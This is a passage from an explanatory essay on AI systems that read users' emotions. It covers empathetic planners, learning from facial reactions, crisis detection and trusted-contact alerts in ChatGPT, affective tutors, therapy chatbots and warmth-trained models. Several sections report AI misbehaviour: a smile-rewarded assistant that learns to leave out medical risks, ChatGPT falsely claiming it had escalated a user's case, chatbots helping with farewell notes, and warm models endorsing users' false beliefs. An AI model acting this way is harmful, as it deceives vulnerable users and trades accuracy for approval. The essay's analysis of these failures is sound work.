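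Shvo and McIlraith's main example is Alice, who has panic disorder and agoraphobia and walks to work because the bus is always crowded. Another bus on a similar route is nearly empty, but Alice believes it is crowded too. A planner that assumed Alice shared its view of the world would put her on the fastest bus, crowded or not. Shvo and McIlraith call this planner sympathetic because it puts its own beliefs and preferences in place of hers. Their empathetic planner represents Alice's beliefs separately from its own. It finds that the nearly empty bus is the best way for her to get to work, but that she won't board it while she believes it is crowded, so the plan has to start by telling her that it is nearly empty.

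They say the assistant has enough empathy for the task if the best plans it can find using only what it believes Alice believes match the best plans she would make for herself. In that case, its own plan will be at least as good as hers, even if it knows very little else about her, since it can use everything she knows and whatever else it knows.

In another of their scenarios, the planner considers how asking for help makes a person feel. Alice is visiting her grandmother Rose, who is 91, hard of hearing, and ashamed when she has to ask people to speak up. Alice is speaking softly. Rose could ask her to speak louder, but the planner penalizes that option because it would make Rose feel ashamed. It finds a plan with a lower penalty, which is to send Alice a discreet message.

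Shvo and McIlraith tested the approach by having 40 people rate 12 written scenarios, nine with the empathetic assistant and three with the sympathetic one. For the empathetic assistant, 87% agreed that it had taken Alice's perspective, and 82% agreed that they would find it helpful in her place. On a five-point scale for perspective-taking, the empathetic assistant averaged 4.21 and the sympathetic one averaged 1.72.

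The gap is large, but the sympathetic assistant was a weak baseline. It recommended a crowded bus to a woman with agoraphobia and a dark, deserted street to a woman who wanted to feel safe. An assistant that listed both routes and let Alice choose would have been a stronger baseline. The ratings are also opinions about stories, so they don't measure whether an assistant would get anyone to work faster or with less fear.

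The larger difficulty is that the planner needs an accurate picture of Alice. In these tests, the researchers wrote her beliefs and goals into the program and let the assistant know everything relevant about the world. If that picture is wrong, the assistant's plan is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as hers. The planner also does not reason about emotion itself, which Shvo and McIlraith leave to future work. It represents Alice's fear only as a kind of plan she will not carry out, and her preferences as costs. The method is also slow, because the number of facts the planning software must track grows exponentially as people's beliefs about one another's beliefs become more complicated.

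Planning is attractive for the biopsy patient when her fear depends on a belief that the assistant can discover and correct, as with the anaesthetic. It is less useful for a patient who understands her situation perfectly and is frightened of it.

### Learning from people's faces

A machine might learn what a person wants by watching how they react to its actions, instead of having someone write it down. Balkenius and colleagues proposed something like this for robots but did not build it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built and tested a system that learns from people's facial reactions.

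The researchers began with a simulated taxi on a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched it drive badly. Their pay depended on its score, which gave them a reason to care. They were told only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Software measured the movements of each viewer's face and head, and a neural network learned to predict from these which of the three events had just occurred. The measurements covered the time before and after each event, because people may wince in anticipation or react late.

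The researchers then had ten new people watch a taxi that started without information about which objects were good. It assigned a probability to each possible ranking of the three objects, updated these probabilities from the viewer's face, and drove as though the most probable ranking were true. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, the ranking it finally rated most probable was one that leads to the best driving. The network also worked to some extent on a new task, in which people watched a robot arm sort rubbish. When Cui and colleagues pooled the viewers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight arm movements agreed fairly well with the true one (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing).

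These results are encouraging for such a small experiment, but random driving is a low baseline, and the signal was faint. Six of the researchers tried the network's task themselves, watching the viewers' faces and ranking the objects. They averaged 0.21 on the same scale, and only one did clearly better than guessing.

The main advantage of this method is that it requires no extra effort from users, who would have reacted anyway. But it works only if they are reacting to the machine's performance. Cui and colleagues ensured this by paying people according to the taxi's earnings and seating them in a quiet room with nothing else to watch. A hospital patient may grimace because her stitches hurt or smile at a message from her sister. Even when she is reacting to the assistant, a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, as Cui and colleagues point out.

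Using reactions as a reward brings a worse problem, the same one that would lead a robot to stop vaccinating children because they cry. Suppose the assistant tries two ways of talking about the biopsy, each with 100 patients. When it lists the risks, 20 patients smile. When it tells them there is nothing to worry about, 70 do. If its reward is one point per smile, it will learn to leave out the risks. Better recognition would not solve this, because the assistant may already have read every face correctly, and every smile may have been sincere. The fault lies in the goal, because smiles were supposed to indicate a good conversation and the assistant found a way to get them without one. Some researchers have deliberately rewarded smiles in a limited way. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier system by Zadok and colleagues that helped a learning agent explore by steering it towards behaviour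 that the system predicted would make people smile.

In principle, the EMPATHIC framework avoids this problem, because the agent's goal is to achieve what the person values and it treats reactions only as evidence of that. An agent that followed the framework would give little weight to a smile after a joke, since jokes make people smile whether or not the care is good. But the network that Cui and colleagues trained cannot make this correction. They gave it only the viewer's movements, and not the agent's latest action, so that it could transfer to new tasks. This did little harm in the taxi game, where the taxi could please people only by earning them money. An assistant that talks can please people in many other ways, and flattery is one of the easiest.

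People can exploit the method too. Cui and colleagues imagine a hospital robot that tries to get through busy corridors without disturbing anyone. Someone who knew it adapts to reactions could fake annoyance to influence where it goes, at the expense of everyone else in the corridor.

A hospital could limit the damage by using reactions only to find the parts of an explanation that need review, as with the biopsy video. It could then choose between alternative versions by checking whether patients can name the main risks the next morning.

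### A deployed case: chatbots that look for signs of crisis

The largest systems that act on people's emotional states are general chatbots, which look for signs, mostly in text, that a user is in danger. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

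In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. In August 2026, NPR applied the first figure to ChatGPT's reported 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million people a week. The same calculation gives 630,000 for psychosis or mania.

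These are large numbers of people but very small shares, and rare states are hard to detect without many false alarms. If 1,500 of a million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and a detector finds 90% of them, the number of people it wrongly flags depends almost entirely on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
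| 5% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be excellent for a system that reads faces, seven in eight flags here would be wrong. Across 900 million users, the detector would wrongly flag about 9 million people every week. OpenAI makes the same point using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

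The problem also affects the estimates themselves. If 0.15% were the raw share of users flagged by a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about two thirds of those flags would be false. OpenAI does not give its error rates, but it warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially.

A flag that is probably wrong can justify a minor response but not an intrusive one. Suppose a chatbot flags eight people as possibly suicidal, but only one needs help. If it shows them all a helpline number, the other seven lose a few seconds. If it tells a relative of each person that they may be suicidal, it could embarrass the seven and might make them and others less open with the chatbot, which would make the next crisis harder to detect. The system should therefore respond in stages and require more evidence for each more intrusive step.

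ChatGPT takes roughly this approach, and its least intrusive responses change only the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which the company said applies safety guidelines more consistently. This is a fixed rule of the kind described above, and a false alarm inconveniences the user very little. OpenAI has also trained its models to point people to crisis lines and to refuse to give instructions for self-harm. Since some people reveal their state only gradually, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up over time.

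Even when experts can read the whole conversation, they do not always agree on what the chatbot should say. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. This suggests that knowing a user's state still leaves much uncertainty about the right action.

Detecting a user's distress also does not guarantee the right action. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* (Science News) describes an earlier study in which general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to resources such as helplines in about 25% of conversations.

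Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a larger evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide, but many would urge a user to seek support and, in the same reply, help with a farewell note. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributes this partly to poor detection when the distress comes with a request for a task. That is compatible with Nix's report if chatbots detect distress when it is the topic of the conversation but miss it when it is in the background. In the replies that both urge support and help with the note, though, the model has evidently detected something. It has only added a kind sentence to the action it would have taken anyway, so by the standard of the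 biopsy example, most of the value of reading the user's emotional state is lost.

A chatbot may even claim that a user's distress has triggered an action when it has not. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for weeks in the delusion that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised it was a delusion and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler calls these false promises. They can cause further harm, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

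### Who gets an alert

The most intrusive step is to tell another person. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative to be alerted, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then aim to look at the case within an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

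Human review is a good way to reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 98% of the wrong ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the automated system produces 11,335 flags per million users. Reviewers would pass on 1,215 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones, so 86% of alerts would be justified. But they would have to read all 11,335 conversations, and at five minutes each, reviewing the flags from 900 million users would take more than 21,000 people working full time. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team, which is feasible only if the automated system passes on far fewer cases, either because few users have a contact or because it flags only the most obvious dangers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing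 messages it must review.

Alerts may also fail to arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this failure in the protections for teenagers. Alerts to the police cannot be relied on in every case either, because as of 2025, according to Futurism, OpenAI said it notified them about threats to other people but not about self-harm.

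For adults, the alert goes out only if the user has already chosen a contact, so the system can detect a crisis correctly and still alert nobody. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention Trusted Contact to a new user who was setting up an account. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature does not yet work in voice mode, where a shaking voice would be audible. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

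In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, some people who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But these participants already knew how much other people can help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubts that a chatbot's suggestion will persuade those who have never told anyone, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe that others would be better off without them. Those who have never told anyone may also be the least likely to have given the system a contact.

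## Testing whether the actions became better

To find out whether the alerts that ChatGPT sends to trusted contacts help, someone would have to follow the users the alerts were about and compare them with similar users for whom no alert was sent. OpenAI can count the alerts, and its reviewers can judge how many were justified, but neither number measures whether the alerts help. Most researchers who study empathetic AI measure how accurately a system reads emotions or how empathetic its replies seem, and only a few measure whether people end up better off.

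### Accuracy, perceived empathy and outcome

Suppose the biopsy assistant correctly detects that a patient is frightened, tells her "I can hear that this is hard", and goes on listing the risks at the same speed. She may find the reply kind, but she understands no more than if the assistant had not detected her fear. Now suppose the assistant mistakes a calm patient's hoarse voice for fear and explains everything slowly. She may find the tone condescending, but she may also go into the biopsy better informed.

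According to the four-step argument, an agent that reads emotional signs will choose better actions, so only the outcome for the patient can test the argument. The emotional-intelligence tests on which language models beat people are at best evidence of accuracy. Accuracy is still worth measuring because it helps explain the outcome. If the assistant doesn't help anyone, it may be misreading people, or it may be reading them well and doing nothing useful with the information.

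### A test that would isolate the effect

A hospital could randomly assign patients to four versions of the same assistant. The first reads each patient's voice and acts on the reading. The second doesn't read voices and gives every patient the same explanation. The third receives shuffled readings, so it responds to each patient based on another patient's voice. The fourth asks each patient whether she is worried and acts on her answer.

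The illustrative scores from the biopsy example, in which 20% of patients are frightened, show why the hospital needs all of these.

| Version of the assistant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reading off, brief summary for everyone | 4.00 |
| Shuffled readings | 4.74 |
| Reading off, slow explanation for everyone | 6.40 |
| Reading on | 7.56 |
| Direct question | 8.38 |

If the hospital compared reading only with the brief summary, reading would appear to add 3.56 points. But shuffled readings also add 0.74 points, because they give the slow explanation to 31% of patients at random. The other 2.82 points come from giving it to the right people. Most of the gain disappears if the hospital instead compares reading with giving everyone the slow explanation, so the "off" version should use the best single policy the hospital knows. Otherwise, the trial will overstate the benefit of reading emotions.

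Shuffling the readings matters because emotion-reading systems usually pause more, say more kind things and offer more examples than ordinary systems do, and any of these might help all patients, whatever they feel. With shuffled readings, patients get just as much of this help, but it isn't matched to their own feelings. Some frightened patients will then get the brief summary, so a nurse should check that each patient understands the information before the patient signs the consent form.

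The hospital should choose one main outcome in advance. A good one would be how many of the main risks the patient can explain in her own words the next morning, just before the nurse's check. The person scoring her answers should not know which version of the assistant she used. A test straight after the conversation would miss what she forgets overnight, and a month later the biopsy result would affect her answers. The hospital could also ask her that morning how frightened she is, and after a month whether she regrets her decision. It should not use the assistant's own readings of patients' emotions as the outcome, because an assistant that made patients smile by leaving out the risks would then look successful.

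Such a trial has to be fairly large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Suppose emotion reading improves understanding by half a standard deviation, but only for frightened patients, who make up a fifth of the total. The average benefit is then 0.1 standard deviations, and each group needs 1,600 people. If all patients fill in a short questionnaire about fear beforehand, which the assistant never sees, the hospital can compare the frightened patients separately. Each group then needs only about 320 patients, 64 of them frightened.

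### Tutors that respond to emotion

The closest trials come from education, partly because learning is easier to measure than most benefits. The best-known trial long predates today's language models. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) describes two versions of AutoTutor, a program with an animated face that taught through conversation. The regular version tracked only what students seemed to know. The affective version also used students' faces, posture and side of the conversation to classify them as bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. Its classifications were right about half the time, compared with a quarter for guessing.

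When the affective tutor detected a bad mood, it made a supportive remark that blamed the material or itself, never the student. It also smiled, frowned and changed its tone of voice. Its hints and explanations were the same as the regular tutor's.

In the trial, 84 learners each used one of the two versions for two half-hour sessions on computer literacy. Before and after, they took tests that required reasoning and inference rather than recall. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each learner achieved, so someone who rose from 40% to 70% gained 30 of a possible 60 points and scored 0.5. Among the half who knew less at the start, those with the affective tutor learned more than those with the other version in the second session, by 0.71 standard deviations, but not in the first. They also did better on related topics that the tutor had not covered. The half who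 knew more never benefited from the affective tutor, and in some conditions they did worse with it. D'Mello and colleagues concluded that a tutor should not offer support until students need it.

This trial rightly measured the students' own test scores. But unlike the regular tutor, the affective tutor showed emotion and offered encouragement as well as reading faces, and either of those could explain the result. In *Tough Love*, students read about computer literacy while an on-screen character reacted positively or negatively, and the character's emotions affected only the students who knew little beforehand. *Affect in embodied pedagogical agents*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 2,150 learners, found that the use of emotion in such characters correlated with motivation at 0.35, with remembering the material at 0.29 and with applying it elsewhere at 0.26. Beginners might therefore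 have learned as much from a tutor that encouraged them at random moments.

The samples were also small. If the groups were about equal in size, each comparison between the tutors within a knowledge group involved about 21 learners on each side. With two knowledge groups and two sessions, the researchers had four chances to find a difference. Even if the result is real, a tutor could act on it without a camera, by using the test at the start to identify beginners and encouraging them from the second session onwards.

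Many similar tutors followed. *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) covers 30 studies of 27 systems, so it can include few repeated tests of the same system.

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a clean comparison between using emotional readings and ignoring them. Thirty people aged 15 to 55 each had two sessions of up to ten minutes with a tutor based on a language model, one on geometry and one on probability. The system analysed their faces and messages both times but used the results in only one session, mainly to decide whether to challenge or encourage them. The order was random, and participants did not know which version they had. They generally rated the session higher when the tutor used its readings.

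Participants also took knowledge tests before and after the sessions, but Kar and colleagues do not report whether people learned more with the readings in use. They do report that positive facial expressions lasted longer, an average of 1.14 seconds compared with 0.93. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because people smile at a pleasant tutor whether or not they are learning probability.

The readings were poor. When participants corrected the system's labels afterwards, only 60% had been right. The system recognized 98% of the negative moments but only 15% of the neutral ones, so it often tried to cheer up people who were merely thinking. Participants still preferred this version, which suggests they may have liked the encouragement whatever prompted it. A comparison group that received responses based on shuffled readings would have shown whether the readings mattered.

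An automatic test of MathBuddy gave a similar result. Kar and colleagues used a scoring program to compare tutors' replies with reference replies. A small language model won 28% of these comparisons on its own, 21% when given the student's emotion, and 37% when also given advice on how to respond to each emotion. They did not test advice to encourage every student regardless of emotion, so the gain may have come from the teaching advice alone. For the larger model LearnLM, adding both the emotion and the advice raised the win rate from 59% to 82% with simple instructions, but left it at 46% with more detailed ones.

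*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a tutor that can change its style in the middle of an answer. It watches the user's face through a webcam and estimates whether they are engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. At the end of a sentence, it can switch to an example, an analogy, simpler words, a summary or a sympathetic tone. It waits for persistent evidence before switching, so that a brief facial movement such as a blink does not trigger a change.

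Twenty people used Aura, GPT-4o and Llama-3 (the Meta model on which Aura runs) to learn to distinguish commonly confused concepts. They rated their own understanding before and after each task, then classified four new examples.

| | Aura | Llama-3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated learning gain | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| Time spent with the tutor | 73 s | 100 s | 93 s |

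People felt that they had learned more from Aura than from Llama-3, but their quiz scores showed no such difference. Scores were near 90% on every system, which left little room for improvement. A test across all three systems also found no significant difference in self-rated gain. The better result is that people using Aura reached the same score in about a quarter less time than with Llama-3, which is a real benefit.

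It is less clear whether the webcam input helped people finish faster. All three systems displayed text at the same fixed speed, so shorter answers would save time by themselves, and participants praised Aura for being concise. Schuchert and Holz could have tested this by giving Aura webcam video of another participant's face. This would have kept every component in place, avoiding the problem they describe, that removing any component would turn Aura back into plain Llama-3. If people had finished just as fast, the benefit would have come from Aura's style of explaining.

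Better language models do not necessarily make reading users' emotions more useful. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) compares tutors based on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without information about the student's face. Human judges generally found the teaching about equally good, though they sometimes preferred the tutors that had the information. They were judging replies, so we still don't know what students learned from them.

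### What ratings of empathy measure

In medicine, the most quoted evidence for empathetic AI comes from ratings. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' answers to patients' questions with those of doctors, nurses and other staff (*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, British Medical Bulletin). Raters found a chatbot more empathetic in 13 of the studies, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable numbers gave an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. A randomly chosen chatbot answer therefore has about a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a randomly chosen professional's answer.

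The studies used real questions from patients, but the people who asked them never rated the answers. Instead, doctors, students, laypeople or other patients read and rated them afterwards. Even in the one randomised trial, where the chatbot spoke with people at a hospital reception desk, the raters worked from transcripts. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. The results also varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular ward.

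The conditions of the comparisons may explain part of the chatbots' lead. Many of the professionals were answering strangers, some on public forums such as Reddit. They replied to their own patients, with access to the records, in only two studies. The chatbot did better in one and the doctors did better in the other. The length of the answers also matters. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers beat those of the surgical staff, but its brief answers did not clearly beat them. Howcroft and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved.

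Howcroft and colleagues conclude in their review that text chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. That follows only if outsiders' ratings reflect what patients experience, and they note that patients and professionals rate empathy differently. They also call the effect on patients' health uncertain. A kind answer can contain bad advice, and training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. The ratings also don't show that reading patients' emotions made the answers kind, because no study compared a chatbot with the same chatbot ignoring the patient's feelings.

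People's choices do not match their ratings either. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger discuss a study their team published in *Communications Psychology*. Participants rated an AI system's responses as more empathetic than people's and said the AI's responses made them feel more heard and cared for. Even trained crisis responders mostly scored lower than the AI. Yet when participants could choose, they preferred to receive empathy from people, which the researchers call the "AI empathy choice paradox". Frequent users of AI were no more willing to choose it than other participants.

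One explanation is that people value the effort another person makes for them because it shows that they matter to somebody. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants thought the AI had put *more* effort into its responses, though they may have been answering as if a person had written them. Greater perceived effort did go with greater perceived empathy, and more strongly for human responses than for the AI's. Another explanation is that people misjudge in advance what will comfort them. Participants' choices and ratings can't establish which explanation is right, because they don't show who felt better a week later. Wenger also points out that the real alternative to an AI system is often nobody.

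If half the patients in a hospital's trial refuse to talk to the assistant, a benefit among the other half is weak evidence that it helps the ward as a whole. The hospital should therefore include in its results every patient it assigned to a version of the assistant, even those who gave up after one sentence and asked for a nurse.

### Trials that measured well-being

Fewer studies measure outcomes than ratings. In a meta-analysis of health chatbots, Qin (2025) finds that good communication improves users' opinions and psychological outcomes, but that too few studies measure health to support a firm conclusion about it.

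*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

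On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month may have led some to talk more.

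The comparison between the two voices is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them. The researchers had instructed the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive. An automatic classifier rated 43% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. Yet the two voices had almost the same estimated effect on loneliness relative to text (−0.03 and −0.04). Text messages were the most empathetic, at 47%, but people who used text ended up lonelier and more dependent than voice users who spent the same time. Evidently, users of a chatbot that shows much more empathy can end up about as lonely as other users, or lonelier.

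The researchers adjusted these comparisons for time spent, but the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of the voice's effect. The trial also varied how the chatbot *expressed* emotion, and no group had a version that ignored the user's feelings, so it cannot show what reading them contributes.

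An average over people who chat for five minutes a day may also miss those most affected. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. To measure how a chatbot affects these users, a trial has to recruit them deliberately.

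Therabot is a text chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 of them used the chatbot. The other 104 were on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did.

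This is much better evidence than a rating, because the patients' own symptoms improved and they were randomly assigned to get the chatbot or wait. A waiting list is a sensible comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. The trial's leader, Nicholas Jacobson, says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". But people on a waiting list miss the therapeutic techniques, the daily attention, the expectation of getting better and any response to their feelings. Therabot's designers combined established techniques with the general ingredients of good therapy, and the trial cannot separate their effects. Therabot might work just as well if it taught everyone the same exercises in the same friendly tone, however they felt.

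To test whether adapting to users' feelings helps, the researchers would have to give both groups Therabot but let only one group's version adapt. That is harder than switching off a webcam, because users express distress in the same messages the chatbot has to answer. The researchers could instead have one program estimate the user's state and decide whether to continue the exercise, slow down or ask a question. The chatbot would carry out that decision without seeing the estimate. They could then shuffle the estimates between users in the other group and leave everything else unchanged. Checks for suicidal thoughts should stay on for everyone.

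## When responding to feelings makes the action worse

A trial might find that people do better when a chatbot doesn't respond to their feelings. Some critics of empathy argue that it often leads people to act wrongly, and experiments since 2025 have found that many language models give worse answers to users who sound sad.

### The case against empathy

David Hume held that people approve of an action because they share the pleasure it brings to others. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of emotions, but denies that they depend on empathy, by which he means affective empathy.

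Someone who sees a robbery and shares the victim's feelings will feel vulnerable and desperate, but condemning the robber means feeling anger, a different emotion with a different target. The anger doesn't have to be caused by a shared feeling, either. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it, and they can object to a theft simply because it is a theft. Prinz also doubts that children need empathy to learn right from wrong, since they could learn it through punishment, fear of losing a parent's love and imitating angry adults. Defenders of empathy often cite psychopaths, who lack it and seem morally blind, but Prinz replies that psychopaths also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so punishment affects them less.

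These arguments are good evidence that people can make moral judgements without empathy, but not that they judge equally well without it, so Prinz adds that empathy is biased. The psychologist Paul Bloom makes this his main charge in a 2016 book also called *Against Empathy*. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, quote his comparison of empathy to a spotlight, which picks out certain people here and now and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy favours people who are nearby and similar to oneself, and a single victim over many. In one experiment that Prinz cites, people who had read about a woman waiting for medical treatment overwhelmingly chose to move her up the list, ahead of patients in greater need.

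### Replies to Prinz and Bloom

Persson and Savulescu accept that empathy has these biases but think that reason can partly correct them. On their account, empathising means imagining feeling as another person does, which people can do deliberately. Someone who expects severe pain this afternoon imagines it at once, but hardly imagines pain expected next year. They can still reason that next year's pain will be just as bad and make an effort to imagine it. Similarly, people can imagine the suffering of one member of a large group and remind themselves that each of the others suffers as much.

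Bloom would rather rely on compassion and concern than on empathy. Persson and Savulescu answer that these also favour people who are close or identifiable, probably because empathy produces them. This is a fair reply to Bloom's suggestion that concern is free of this bias, but it is weaker evidence that concern needs empathy, because a limited attention span could bias both empathy and concern.

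In this account, reason works out whose suffering matters and empathy mostly supplies the motive. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, argues that empathy also contributes to the judgement itself, provided that people regulate their empathic reactions. Even Prinz allows that empathy can make some wrongs more noticeable. The four-step argument depends on this modest kind of moral knowledge. For example, a nurse who hears the fear in a patient's voice learns that there is a decision to make.

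### Whether the objection applies to a machine

Prinz and Bloom object to affective empathy. Bloom calls cognitive empathy "morally neutral" because con men and torturers have it as well as good people. A system that only reads emotions doesn't feel them, so their objection doesn't apply to it directly.

However, a machine can have the same biases as people without having their feelings. For example, an assistant that aims to reduce the distress it detects would send a ward's only free nurse to the patient crying in front of it rather than to three quiet patients down the corridor who are overdue for pain relief.

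Engineers can correct some of this more easily than people can correct themselves. They can write a rule that counts all four patients and gives no extra weight to the one who is crying. But Bloom also complains that empathy is short-sighted because it makes things better now and worse later. Language models have a version of this fault that is harder to remove, because a comforting falsehood makes a conversation go better while the conversation lasts.

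### Training models to sound warm

The most direct test comes from the Oxford Internet Institute paper *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, July 2025). The journal version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports nearly the same figures under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

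The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. Each warm model and its original version answered questions from four collections covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

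The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four topics, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, though the abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack call the claim a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing an "interesting response" and continue from there.

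When questions included a personal sentence expressing sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when users expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, and when the user expressed an emotion as well, their error rate was 12.1 points higher than that of the originals.

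A user's sadness has no bearing on whether coughing stops heart attacks. In decision theory, an agent that uses free information well does not do worse on average for having it. These models did worse even though users had stated their feelings outright, so the fault lay in how the models used the information, not in misreading the users.

The researchers then looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points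 above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not in every case.

### Whether warmth is to blame

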